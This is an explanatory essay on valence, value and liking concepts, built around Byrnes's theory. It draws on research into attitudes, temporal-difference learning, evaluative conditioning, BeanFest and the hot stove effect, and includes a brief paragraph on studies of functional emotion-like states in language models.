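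The model shows that a common scale can produce the effect, but so can a shortcut that doesn't use one. Suppose that each employer picks one feature, discards everyone who is weak on it, and chooses at random among whoever remains. Half the employers pick work ethic and hire Ben, and the other half pick personality and are left with Ann and Sue. This produces the same result without anyone adding anything up. Context effects like this therefore neither refute nor support the common currency. The Palminteri result fits better with a currency that people use mainly for learning.

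### Pleasantness and value as different things

The debate so far has been about value, which people can track without feeling much. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that researchers have confused value with what philosophers call valence, meaning pleasantness. Pleasantness seems to depend on the senses involved. For example, most of the brain's responses to pleasant and unpleasant tastes are not shared with its responses to pleasant and unpleasant sights. The activity that seems common to all the senses occurs in much the same regions as the supposed common currency. The abstract concludes that this general "valence" is value, an abstract format for comparing options, rather than pleasantness. In these terms, Byrnes's valence would be a kind of value.

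Shuster and Levy's experiment fits the proposal, since they found a general value signal and also, in the sensory areas, value signals specific to sight and hearing. But two brain regions can do the same kind of job with different information, and one region can do several jobs, so we can't tell from the location of activity how many kinds of signal there are. Pleasantness and value are also closely connected in behaviour. In Parr's experiments in *Affect, Learning, and Choice* (2026), people preferred options that made them feel better as well as options that brought more reward. Parr argues that a pleasant feeling represents how desirable something is compared with some reference point. If so, pleasantness would be a form of value, or at least contribute to it.

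Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a test case for telling these things apart. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three studies that claim to find "functional" valence in them, meaning states that play the same role as pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model consciously feels anything. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extracted patterns of activity for 171 emotions from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension on which the patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how positive or negative the emotions are. But the same patterns appear whether the emotion belongs to the chatbot, the user or a character in a story, so they may only represent what somebody in the text is feeling. Williams argues that none of the three studies separates valence from preference, judgments of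 value or role-play. He finds better evidence for a common currency in work by Gilg and colleagues, who found that strengthening one pattern of activity could make a model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected, although removing the pattern hardly changed the model's ordinary choices.

### Concept valence without a single scale

Concept valence is how much one concept contributes to the valence of the thoughts that contain it. If the brain has no common scale for value when it decides, a concept may have no single valence. "The gym" could count in favour of a plan because exercise is healthy and against it because exercise is uncomfortable, without the two ever combining into an overall liking. Someone who said "I like the gym" would then be describing how they usually choose, and we couldn't compare how strongly they like "the gym" with how strongly they like "choir".

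Byrnes could give up a lot of precision before reaching that point. To keep or drop a thought, the brain has to judge whether the thought is good enough, and perhaps whether it is better than the last one. It doesn't need a scale on which two small pleasures add up to a large one.

Even if the brain has a common currency only for learning, experience can still teach people to favour plans that involve some concepts and avoid plans that involve others, without thinking each case through. These tendencies would still be learned normative heuristics, but they would carry over less well from one kind of choice to another. Suppose an office worker has learned to pick filing over worse tasks, such as chasing unpaid bills. If they have learned only a tendency to pick filing, they may keep picking it when the alternative is a pleasant walk to the post office.

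## What it means to like or dislike a concept

Filing is an action, so a good feeling about it has an obvious effect on behaviour. It is less clear what liking zoos inclines a person to do. *Valence & Normativity* addresses this by distinguishing feelings about plans, about imagined futures and about concepts.

People tend to act on plans with positive valence, so Byrnes counts the valence of the thought "I'll stand up" as a snap judgment about whether standing up is a good idea. People can also imagine a future, such as a certain candidate winning an election. If they like the thought, they tend to make plans that would bring that future about, so its valence amounts to a judgment that the future would be good. Both are normative assessments. But someone who thinks only "sandwich", and likes it, hasn't judged an action or a state of the world, because the thought doesn't specify whether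 they would eat a sandwich, sell one or paint one.

Byrnes uses a sandwich to explain how liking a future leads to action. Someone imagines eating one for dinner and likes the idea. They don't get up yet, because the thought includes no particular movement. Then they think of something more concrete, such as walking to a place called Saul's and eating a sandwich there. The new thought includes the sandwich dinner and takes on some of its appeal, so they are likely to get up and go. They needn't reason that they want a sandwich, that Saul's sells sandwiches and that they should therefore go to Saul's.

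The new thought also includes the walk, which may put them off in heavy rain. So people can sincerely want a future and do nothing to bring it about. Either they haven't thought of a plan for getting there, or every plan they have thought of includes something they dislike more than they like that future.

### Being for or against something

Alexander asks his readers whether they are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. He expects some to pick a side and others to say it's complicated, but very few to find the question puzzling. But he thinks it is hard to say what the question is about.

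Alexander argues by elimination, starting from the three things people argue about in philosophy textbooks: facts, morality, and policies, which combine the other two. Being pro-Israel isn't a belief about a particular fact, such as whether the Earth is getting warmer, which people can check against temperature records. Nor is it a particular moral view, such as the view that abortion is wrong. That leaves policy, and some policies are related, such as independence for Palestine. But Alexander asks at exactly which latitude a proposed border would stop being pro-Israel and become pro-Palestinian, and he doubts that demonstrators waving signs have an answer.

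The label "pro-Israel" also covers too many policies. They include whether Israel was justified in bombing Gaza in response to rockets, whether it was justified in building a wall, whether Palestinians have a right to return to land taken in 1948, and who should control the Temple Mount. Someone who judged each question on its merits could side with Israel on some and with the Palestinians on others. Alexander concludes that being pro-Israel is a fourth kind of thing, closer to waving a flag. He compares it with emotivism, a theory in moral philosophy on which "donating to charity is good" just expresses a feeling, roughly "Yay charity!", and states no truth.

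The argument about the border is weak. There is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, but "he is tall" is still a claim about his height. The four questions make a better case, provided that people's answers correlate more than the merits of each question would explain. Alexander suggests that a general feeling about the two sides might explain 50% or 75% of the variation in people's answers, but he is inviting readers to guess and has no data. People might also answer all four questions the same way because of a single relevant belief, such as which side would keep to a peace agreement. His list of three may also be incomplete, since being pro-Israel could be a commitment to take Israel's side in disputes, as people do for a friend.

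Polls that use different names for the same thing could help settle this. Alexander mentions that most Americans opposed "Obamacare", the 2010 health insurance law, but supported its individual components when these were explained without the name. One reader objected that this ignores the law's very unpopular parts, such as the requirement to have insurance. This is a good objection, because people can reasonably oppose a package if its worst part outweighs the rest. Another reader recalled polls in which "the Affordable Care Act" had more support than "Obamacare". These are two names for one law, so if the reader remembered correctly, the law's contents can't explain the difference. Some respondents may not have known that it was the same law, but then they were judging it largely by its name.

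### From a feeling to a rule of thumb

Byrnes's idea that a plan gains appeal from the concepts it involves is half of a two-part recipe, which also covers imagined futures. For someone who likes zoos, Byrnes's recipe goes like this:

- The more a possible action or plan involves zoos or resembles things that do, the more likely it is to be something they want to do.
- The more a possible future involves zoos or resembles things that do, the more likely it is to be something they want to bring about.

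For someone who dislikes zoos, both parts are reversed.

Suppose a father who likes zoos is deciding what to do with his children on Sunday. The zoo appeals to him straight away. A butterfly house he has never visited also does, because it resembles a zoo, though it appeals to him a little less. A shortcut to the station through the zoo's car park gains almost no appeal from his liking for zoos, since the zoo is only a small part of that thought. The second part of the recipe applies when he reads that the council may turn an old barracks into a small zoo. He likes the idea of the town having a zoo before he has read what it would cost, and he may sign a petition for it.

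The father's liking for zoos doesn't settle any of these choices. If the new zoo would keep a bear in a concrete pit, his feelings about that affect his decision too. Byrnes also admits that "involves" hides a lot of complexity. For example, a plan to close a zoo involves a zoo, but the father's liking for zoos makes him less keen on it.

The recipe helps explain what people are doing when they argue about zoos in general. Alexander describes such arguments as a game in which one player tries to give a concept good associations and the other tries to give it bad ones. They can link the concept to good or atrocious deeds, or to admired or hated supporters. The first player can also make the concept look like an oppressed underdog. The winner gets an audience that is inclined to agree with them on questions of fact, morality and policy.

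In an argument about zoos, one player might talk about species that zoos have bred and returned to the wild. The other might talk about an elephant swaying in a bare enclosure, or about zoos that once put people on display. According to Byrnes, they are arguing about whether to adopt the rule of thumb. The first player brings up cases where the rule agrees with the second player's existing feelings, such as concern for rare animals. The second brings up cases where it clashes with the first player's feelings. Each hopes to change how much the other's brain relies on the rule.

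Neither player has discussed whether the council should pay for a new penguin pool, but the winner will have an easier time arguing about it. The players' examples could be evidence of how well the rule works if they were a fair sample of plans that involve zoos, but they usually aren't, because each player picks the most extreme ones.

### Principles, habits and beliefs

Disliking zoos is different from believing that it is wrong to keep animals captive for entertainment. The belief is a moral principle that applies only to certain acts. It doesn't apply to a zoo that only nurses injured owls before releasing them, but a person who dislikes zoos may still find a visit there slightly less appealing. People can also hold the principle and love zoos, in which case they will probably feel guilty when they visit one.

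Byrnes wouldn't distinguish very sharply between moral judgments and ordinary wants, because he thinks both depend on valence. In his view, a moral argument moves people only if it connects with something that already has valence for them, such as an animal's suffering. He also thinks people tend to call something moral when others approve of it and when it fits how they want to see themselves.

Liking a concept is different from having a habit. A family that has gone to the zoo on the first Sunday of every month for years may keep going after they have stopped enjoying it. Their habit connects one act with one occasion. Liking zoos, by contrast, can affect choices they have never faced before, such as whether to leave money to a zoo in a will.

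Liking zoos also differs from having beliefs about them. Unlike the belief that zoos have saved species from extinction, the feeling is neither true nor false, though it can lead to good or bad choices. Someone who dislikes zoos can hold that belief without contradicting themselves. A feeling can also outlast the beliefs that supported it. Someone who learns that their favourite zoo's breeding programme never released an animal may still feel slight pleasure when they pass the entrance.

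### Is "zoos are good" a claim?

Byrnes says that the valence of a concept isn't a meaningful normative assessment of anything in particular. One could object that "zoos are good" is a generalisation like "dogs have four legs", which is true and useful even though some dogs have three. "Zoos are good" might mean that most zoos do more good than harm, or that the world is better with zoos than without. People could find evidence for or against either claim.

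Byrnes could accept this about the sentence, because his point is about the feeling, which people can have without believing any such generalisation. A person may decide that most zoos do more harm than good and still like zoos. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, although "capitalism" sounds good to Byrnes and bad to his friend. They can agree because they also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out. If their feelings were generalisations about capitalist policies, they would be about different sets of policies and wouldn't really contradict each other.

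Still, the objection shows that Alexander and Byrnes go too far when they call arguments about broad concepts meaningless. A rule of thumb works well if it leads someone to choices they would still endorse after more thought, and whether liking zoos does this depends on which choices they face. Liking them may work well for a parent in a city with one excellent zoo but badly for an inspector of roadside zoos. People who argue about zoos in general rarely say whose choices they have in mind, which makes their arguments vague but not meaningless.

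The problem gets worse as concepts get broader. Byrnes points out that "religion" covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket he bought in a Vatican gift shop. One strong feeling is unlikely to suit such different things. Someone with a strong feeling about religion will either misjudge particular cases or start redefining "religion" to fit the feeling.

### How well general attitudes predict behaviour

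Psychologists call an evaluation of something an attitude. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) distinguish attitudes towards things, such as a national park or the Catholic Church, from attitudes towards actions, such as visiting the park. This is close to Byrnes's distinction between concepts and plans.

Early attempts to predict behaviour from attitudes had little success. In 1969, Wicker reviewed the research and found that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that attitudes don't help to predict behaviour at all. Most of the mismatches in his review came from comparing a general attitude with a single act. In one study, white people's attitudes towards black people did not predict whether they would agree to have their picture taken with a black person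 of the opposite sex.

In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes to religion with several questionnaires and asked them whether they performed each of 100 acts connected with it. Ajzen and colleagues report that the attitudes typically predicted any one act poorly, but their correlations with the total for all 100 acts ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

If liking a concept works as a rule of thumb, it should predict what someone does across many acts better than it predicts any single act. Going to church also involves getting up early and seeing certain people, and feelings about those things may outweigh feelings about religion. Other considerations affect whether someone prays or gives money. Across 100 religious acts, these other influences largely cancel out, while liking religion consistently makes the acts more likely. Thurstone, who developed an early method of measuring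 attitudes, pointed out in 1931 that two people can feel equally favourable towards something and show it in quite different ways. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of two people who like the church equally, one of whom gives money while the other gives time.

Liking religion can have a very small effect on each act and still correlate strongly with the total. Suppose each of the 100 acts correlates at only 0.1 with liking religion, and the acts have nothing else in common, so any two of them correlate at 0.01. If the liking and each act have a standard deviation of 1, the total has a covariance of 100 × 0.1 = 10 with the liking and a standard deviation of √(100 + 9,900 × 0.01), or about 14.1. The correlation between the total and the liking is then 10 ÷ 14.1, or about 0.71. So even the highest correlation in the 1974 study is compatible with liking religion having very little effect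 on whether someone goes to church on a particular Sunday.

The study also doesn't show that the liking causes the acts. People reported their own behaviour, and those who pray a lot may infer from their praying that they like religion. Weigel and Newman (1976) partly avoided this problem in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town, and then spent eight months offering them opportunities to do various things for the environment. Attitudes had an average correlation of 0.29 with single acts, and again predicted the combined acts better. The residents could still have based their attitudes on what they had done before the study, and the sample was small.

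Attitudes towards an act predict that act much better than attitudes towards a broad concept do. In a 1969 study by Ostrom, the median correlation between attitudes to the church and acts such as attending it or donating to it was 0.19. In a 1971 study by Kothandapani, the median correlation between attitudes to using birth control and using it was 0.68. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the research in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* and found strong relations only when the attitude and the behaviour involved at least the same target and the same action. Armitage and Christian would therefore predict whether someone will exercise at the gym next week by asking how that person feels about exercising there next week. These findings support distinguishing between liking a concept and liking a plan, though people who say how they feel about exercising next week may partly be reporting what they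 already intend to do.

Besides the match between attitude and act, how much an issue affects someone can change how well their attitude predicts what they do. Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposed graduation exam, then recorded whether each student signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign and how many hours they pledged. Attitudes correlated with these acts at 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and at 0.60 to 0.74 among the third whom it would affect most. The acts were the same for both groups, so some attitudes must influence single acts more than others. On Byrnes's account, one reason could be that students who expected to take the exam thought about it more vividly when they saw the petition.

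### Stored or built on the spot?

After early attempts to predict people's behavior from their attitudes failed, Wicker concluded that there was little evidence that people have "stable, underlying attitudes." Later studies answered his doubts about prediction, but psychologists still disagree about what people have in their heads when they like something.

Russell Fazio treats an attitude as an association in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. If the association is strong, the evaluation comes to mind as soon as the person encounters the thing, and it affects how they see it. Norbert Schwarz argues that people construct evaluations when they need them, from whatever information comes to mind. On his view, someone might say they dislike zoos after watching a film about a caged bear and say they like zoos after a day out with their children, and neither answer would be truer than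 the other.

An experiment by Regan and Fazio compared attitudes based on experience with attitudes based on descriptions. Some participants worked on five types of puzzle, while others only read about them and saw solved examples. All of them rated their interest in each type, then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. The correlations between stated interest and two measures of what people chose were 0.51 and 0.54 for those who had tried the puzzles, but only 0.22 and 0.20 for the others. Fazio could explain the difference by saying that direct experience creates stronger associations. Schwarz could reply that people who have tried a puzzle have better information about it, and so are more likely to reach the same judgment twice.

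Zajonc found that people tend to like things they have seen before, even when they don't recognise them. This seems to support the idea that attitudes are stored, because people can't easily reconstruct a liking from facts they don't remember. But having seen something before may also make it easier to take in, and people could mistake that ease for liking.

Byrnes's account combines the two views. The brain has a learned valence for "zoo", but a person's answer to "Do you like zoos?" may still depend on whether they think of the penguins or the bear. The account is plausible but hard to test, because it is consistent with both stable and changing answers.

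Time pressure might help distinguish the theories. People in a hurry have less time to construct an evaluation, so a stored liking for zoos should have more influence on their choices. Researchers have studied whether general attitudes predict behaviour better under time pressure, but Ajzen and colleagues report that consistent effects have been hard to find for many of the conditions psychologists have tried.

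## How concepts acquire good or bad feelings

Nobody is born liking zoos, so whether people store the liking or work it out each time, something in their lives must have produced it. Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) list several ways people can acquire such feelings. People may hear about something and form beliefs about it, or try it and find the results pleasant or harmful. They may notice themselves choosing it freely and infer that they must like it. They can also come to like or dislike it just because it repeatedly appears with other things they already like or dislike.

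Byrnes attributes much of how concepts acquire good or bad feelings to one learning process. In *Valence & Normativity*, he says that the brain guesses a thought's valence from the valence of similar past thoughts. If no innate drive overrides the guess, it becomes the thought's actual valence, so the guess tends to confirm itself. This could explain why someone keeps liking zoos for years without visiting one, but not how the liking started or why it ever changes.

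### Learning from what comes next

Byrnes says that the process has "some relation" to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, and leaves the details aside. The simplest version of the method uses one rule:

V(X) ← V(X) + α[r + γV(Y) − V(X)]

X is a situation or a thought, and Y is whatever comes next. V(X) is the learner's current estimate of how good X is, and V(Y) is the same for Y. The arrow means that the learner replaces the old estimate of X with the result on the right. The remaining symbols are:

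- r, the reward that arrives on the way from X to Y.
- γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the value of the next step counts now.
- α (alpha), the learning rate, also from 0 to 1, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. It is positive if X led to something better than the learner expected, and negative if X led to something worse.

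Suppose someone installs an app that greets them with a friendly message. Opening the app (X) starts with a value of 0, and the message (Y) has a fixed value of +1. No reward arrives in between, so r = 0. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The first time they open the app, the prediction error is 0 + 1 × 1 − 0 = 1, and V(X) rises by half of that, to 0.5. The second time, the error is 0.5, so V(X) rises to 0.75, and the third time it reaches 0.875. Each opening closes half the remaining gap, until opening the app seems almost as good as the message. With γ = 0.9, V(X) would level off at 0.9 instead.

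Value also moves back to earlier steps. The person has to pick up their phone before opening the app, and picking it up starts at 0 too. The first time, opening the app is still worth 0, so the value of picking up the phone doesn't change. The second time, opening the app is worth 0.5, so the value of picking up the phone rises to 0.25. The third time, opening the app is worth 0.75, and the value of picking up the phone rises to 0.5. After a few weeks, the person may feel a slight pull towards the phone without thinking of the message.

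If the company then removes the greeting and the person finds a blank screen worth 0, V(X) falls from 0.875 to about 0.44 the first time they open the app and to about 0.22 the second time. The estimate falls only when they open the app, so someone who deleted it the day before the change would keep the old estimate.

Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts and pauses in the firing of dopamine neurons signal the prediction error. They are less sure what determines it, a question Mahajan and Seymour (2025) address in a preprint, *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*. Parr's finding that pleasant feelings influence choices alongside reward suggests that the reward term, r, includes more than money or points. If feelings count as reward, what people learn next depends partly on what they already like.

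### Learning inside a train of thought

Byrnes claims that X and Y can both be thoughts. If one thought often leads straight to another, the valence of the earlier thought should move towards that of the later one. For example, a father at his desk might think of the zoo, which reminds him of his daughter laughing at the penguins. If this happens often enough, the idea of a zoo should become more attractive to him, even without a visit. Someone who keeps telling him about a bear in a concrete pit could make the idea less attractive in the same way. An argument about zoos in general could therefore change his feelings without changing his mind about any particular zoo.

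The rule also makes a prediction about mixed feelings. Someone's mind may flip between thinking of the gym as a way to keep a resolution, with a value of +1, and as a cold and noisy place, with a value of −1. Let r = 0 and γ = 1 again, but let α = 0.1, on the assumption that a passing thought teaches less than an event. Going from the resolution to the cold changes the value of the resolution to 1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8. Going back changes the value of the cold to −1 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 1) = −0.82. If the flipping continues, the two values drift together:

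| Times back and forth | Keeping the resolution | Cold and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 0.08 | −0.17 |

Byrnes expects the resolution to become less motivating and the cold to become less off-putting. He thinks the brain's world-model changes at the same time, along with its web of associations, so that thinking of the cold might, for instance, come to include some thought of the resolution. If the cold bothered someone less, an experimenter would have trouble telling whether the change in feelings or the change in the world-model was responsible.

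The calculation must be incomplete, because it predicts that mixed feelings would disappear within minutes, and people have mixed feelings about gyms for years. Real visits probably keep the values of the two thoughts different. A cold changing room gives another negative r, which lowers the value of the cold again, and the satisfaction of having gone raises the value of the resolution. When r = 0, each step can only move a value towards the value of the next thought. Daydreaming could therefore spread good and bad feelings, but it couldn't make anything seem better than the best thing it led to. On Byrnes's account, these feelings come originally from innate drives.

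### Value can spread to things that never brought a reward

Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, tested whether rewarding one thing makes people favour another that they associate with it. Medical Xpress' *Study links hippocampus with unconscious bias* (2012) describes the procedure. While lying in a brain scanner, 31 volunteers saw patterned circles, each always paired with the same picture of a face, a body part or a landscape. Next they saw the circles alone, and half the circles earned them $1. Finally, they chose between two circles or between two pictures for a possible reward. The pictures had never come with money, but most people tended to choose the ones that had been paired with the rewarded circles. The researchers excluded three volunteers who showed no sign of learning which circles paid.

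The learning rule alone doesn't predict this. The pictures appeared with the circles only before any circle was worth anything, so by that rule the value of every picture should have stayed at 0. Wimmer, Daw and Shohamy (2012), in *Generalization of value in reinforcement learning by humans*, argue more generally that basic reinforcement learning doesn't explain how people use what they know about the relations between things.

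The rule would work, however, if seeing a circle reminded people of its picture, so that they thought of the picture just before the money arrived. Wimmer and Shohamy found signs of this. They could predict the bias in people's choices from activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from the reactivation of memories of the pictures, and from how closely memory and reward regions worked together. The people whose hippocampus was most active while they were learning about the circles were more likely to choose the associated pictures. According to Medical Xpress, they reported being unaware of the associations.

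Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal structure in associative retrieval*, ran almost the same task while recording the brain's magnetic fields, which shows the timing of brain activity much more precisely. A program that had learned to recognise brain activity for faces, bodies and scenes could detect the missing picture's category about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after its circle appeared. The outcome came 3.5 seconds after the circle, so people seem to have recalled the picture in time for the reward to affect its value. As a group, participants strongly preferred the rewarded circles but didn't prefer the pictures associated with them (p = 0.9). However, one component of the recalled activity was stronger in people who later favoured those pictures. This correlation supports the proposed mechanism, but the lack of a group preference shows that the effect on choices isn't very reliable.

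Liashenko, Dizaji and colleagues (2020), in *Memory guidance of value-based decision making at an abstract level of representation*, had more success with faces. Thirty volunteers saw six pairs of computer-generated faces, then learned that half of the second faces brought money. They chose a rewarded face over an unrewarded one 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also preferred the partners of rewarded faces to the partners of unrewarded ones, though no partner had ever brought money. They did so 65% of the time, after an adjustment for how well they had learned about the rewarded faces, and 63% of the time when the partners were shown from a new angle. Value had apparently spread to the person in the picture rather than to one image, which is encouraging for a theory about concepts. It hadn't spread to faces in general, since people preferred some partners to others.

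In both experiments, people might have worked out the answer only when they had to choose. They could have seen a face, recalled its partner, remembered that the partner had brought a reward, and picked the face for that reason, even if the face itself had acquired no value beforehand. Liashenko and colleagues found that people chose between the never-rewarded faces about as quickly as between the rewarded ones, which counts somewhat against an extra step of reasoning. But a study of rats, *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, favours inference, as its title indicates. The experimenters taught 21 rats that one sound led to another, and then that the second sound meant food. When the rats heard the first sound again, they went to the food cup more than they did for a comparable sound that had led to nothing. So an animal without language can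 connect the first sound with food, but its behaviour doesn't show when it makes that connection.

A bigger problem for Byrnes is that the human choices may not reflect valence. Liashenko and colleagues asked people which face was more likely to lead to money, which is a question of fact. When they asked how much people liked the faces, those that had been paired with winning faces but never rewarded themselves showed no gain in liking. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues likewise found that people came to like the circles that had paid, but not the pictures paired with them, any more than before. Byrnes could fairly reply that valence shows up in what people choose rather than in what they say they like, since wanting and liking can differ greatly. But a person who chooses a face because they expect it to lead to money may not feel drawn to it at all.

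### Liking things for the company they keep

Psychologists use the term evaluative conditioning for a change in how much someone likes a thing after it appears together with something they already like or dislike. In a typical experiment, people might see an unfamiliar symbol several times next to a picture of a smiling baby, and a different symbol next to a picture of a rotting tooth. Later the experimenter shows each symbol alone and asks how much people like it. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) explain that the symbol has to appear alone because otherwise people might be reacting to the picture.

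*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.582). About 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one procedure. The effect was weaker after researchers repeatedly showed the symbol without its companion. The learning rule predicts this, because the symbol then leads to nothing good or bad and its value should return towards 0.

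Walther and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20. The series 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 from the app levels off in a similar way, but faster. This similarity is only weak evidence for the rule, because almost any account of learning predicts that the twentieth pairing adds less than the second.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether people have to notice the pairing. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects when people were aware of which things were paired, and when the pleasant or unpleasant picture stayed on the screen long enough for them to see it consciously. Some later experiments checked awareness separately for each symbol and found that liking changed only when people knew what that symbol had been paired with.

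These checks can misclassify people in both directions. The researcher asks afterwards which picture went with which symbol, and someone who has forgotten may reason that they like the symbol, so it was probably with the baby. They then give the right answer and count as aware, even if their liking arose without awareness. Other people may notice a pairing at the time but forget it before the test, and so count as unaware. Hutter, Sweldens and colleagues (2012), in *Dissociating Contingency Awareness and Conditioned Attitudes*, used a method meant to separate memory from liking, and reported that some conditioning happens without awareness.

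*One Link to Link Them All* (Arunkumar, Rothermund and Giesen, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, planned before any data were collected, in which people learned that one stimulus went with another and then that the second called for a certain response. The first stimulus also came to prompt the response, and the second experiment replicated this result. But the effect depended on whether people were aware of both connections. The experiments tested trained actions rather than liking, so they can't settle the argument about evaluative conditioning. They do make it less safe to assume that value would spread just as well in Wimmer and Shohamy's task among people who noticed nothing, whatever their volunteers reported.

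### How avoidance protects a mistaken dislike

Experimenters decide what people see in a conditioning study, but outside the laboratory people often have to try something to find out whether it is any good. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, studied this with a computer game called BeanFest. Players have to survive in a world that contains only beans, which vary in shape from circular to oblong and in number of speckles. Eating a good bean adds 10 units of energy, and a bad one removes 10. Players also lose one unit per turn, so they can't survive by refusing everything. A player who refuses a bean doesn't learn what it would have done.

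In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each. No simple rule, such as "avoid speckles", separated the good beans from the bad. Afterwards the students judged beans without eating them or getting feedback. They correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they had seen before but only 61% of the good ones.

Players learned the bad beans better because they didn't find out what the beans they refused would have done. A player who wrongly thought a bean was good would eat it and discover the mistake. Players avoided beans they wrongly thought were bad, so they went on believing it. Fazio and colleagues tested this explanation with 208 students in a version of the game about points. Half of the students also found out what each bean they refused would have done, and they learned the good and bad beans equally well. If the difference had come from bad outcomes being more memorable,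 these students should still have learned the bad beans better.

The learning rule leads to the same conclusion. If someone avoids X, they never reach Y, so there is no prediction error and V(X) doesn't change. Anything that makes people try more beans should therefore help them learn which ones are good. In another of the experiments, good beans were worth +10 and bad ones −2 for some players, and +2 and −10 for others. The first group accepted beans 73% of the time and the second 63%, and the first group's knowledge of good and bad beans differed less.

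The students also judged beans they had never seen, on a scale from −1 (everyone called the bean bad) to +1 (everyone called it good). New beans scored −0.43 if they most resembled a bad bean, −0.22 if they were equally similar to a good and a bad one, and −0.08 even if they most resembled a good one. The students gave more weight to resemblance to a bad bean than to a good one. This was partly because they had learned the bad beans better, but the tendency remained after the researchers allowed for that, and also among players who got full feedback. So avoidance explains why people know less about good things than bad ones, but not why they are suspicious of new things. Fazio and colleagues attribute the suspicion to a general bias towards the negative, but this is more a label than an explanation.

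The experiments concern people's evaluations of beans, and at least some of these may be judgments about what a bean does rather than feelings about it. Fazio and colleagues chose the words "good" and "bad" partly because asking whether people liked a bean would have sounded odd. They point out that most people approve of vitamin pills, but few would say they like them.

### Being told

People may hear that oysters are delicious or slimy before ever eating one. In the last BeanFest experiment, Fazio and colleagues compared this kind of secondhand information with experience. Each of 75 students read a note about circular beans with few speckles. The note was handwritten, supposedly by an earlier player who had done very well, and either recommended the beans or warned against them. A second note, apparently from someone who had followed the advice, confirmed it. The advice was true for some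 students and false for others.

Students whom the note had wrongly encouraged ate the beans, lost energy, and by the fourth opportunity avoided them as much as students who had received an accurate warning. Students whom the note had wrongly warned mostly never corrected their mistake. They ate fewer of the beans from the start, didn't catch up over 15 opportunities, and at the end judged the beans much less accurately than any other group did.

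Experience therefore corrected what people had been told, but only if they got that experience. In the previous section's puzzle study, interests that people had formed only by reading about the puzzles poorly predicted what they would later play with. This suggests that second-hand attitudes may be weak, but the false warning shows how even a weak one could last if it keeps people from testing it.

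The advice had to be believable. In an earlier experiment with milder wording and no confirming note, it had no clear effect overall. About half of those students acted on it at first, and only they showed the same pattern. A false warning also had an effect beyond making students avoid the beans. Among students for whom the beans were good, the advice still predicted their final judgments after the researchers controlled for how often they had eaten the beans, so some seem to have believed the note more than their own results.

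### The hot stove

Each bean in BeanFest has the same effect every time, but most things in life are less consistent. A good restaurant, for example, sometimes serves a bad meal. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that this inconsistency alone is enough to create a bias. They argue that anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against alternatives that at first seem worse than they are. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids even cold ones.

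Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal (+1) three times out of four and a bad one (−1) otherwise, so a visit is worth +0.5 on average. Diners start with an estimate of 0, learn with α = 0.5 and go back unless their estimate is negative. A quarter of them have a bad first meal, which lowers their estimate to −0.5, and they never return. The others' estimates rise to +0.5, but a quarter of these diners have a bad second meal, which lowers their estimate to −0.25, and they stop going too. After two visits, about 44% of diners have given up on a restaurant they ought to like. Diners who overrate a bad restaurant after a lucky first meal soon correct their mistake, because they go back.

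A diner with α = 0.5 will leave after any bad meal, however many good ones came before it. With α = 0.1, two good meals are enough to make them stay after a bad one. This agrees with Denrell and March's finding that slower, less precise or more forgetful learners are readier to do risky and new things. But these learners are also slower to give up on alternatives that are poor. Denrell and March add that the bias can look like a trait. Someone who always orders the same dish may seem cautious by nature when they have merely been unlucky with the others.

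Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who choose a disliked option less often but don't avoid it altogether. They collect less evidence about it than about options they like, so their mistakes about it take longer to correct.

If Byrnes is right about learning within thought, the same bias should affect ideas. Someone who dislikes the thought of a budget will tend to drop it before they think of the holiday that budgeting would pay for, so the thought's valence doesn't improve. This can happen even if nobody forbids them to think about budgets or hides facts about budgets from them.

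### Associations or beliefs?

Psychologists disagree about why pairing a symbol with a smiling baby makes people like the symbol. On associative accounts, repeated pairing links the two in memory, so the symbol starts to evoke some of the good feeling that the baby does, even if the person has no belief about how they are connected. On propositional accounts, the person forms a belief, such as "this symbol goes with nice things", and infers from it that the symbol is good. The accounts make different predictions about people who don't notice the pairing, and about people who are told about it but never see it.

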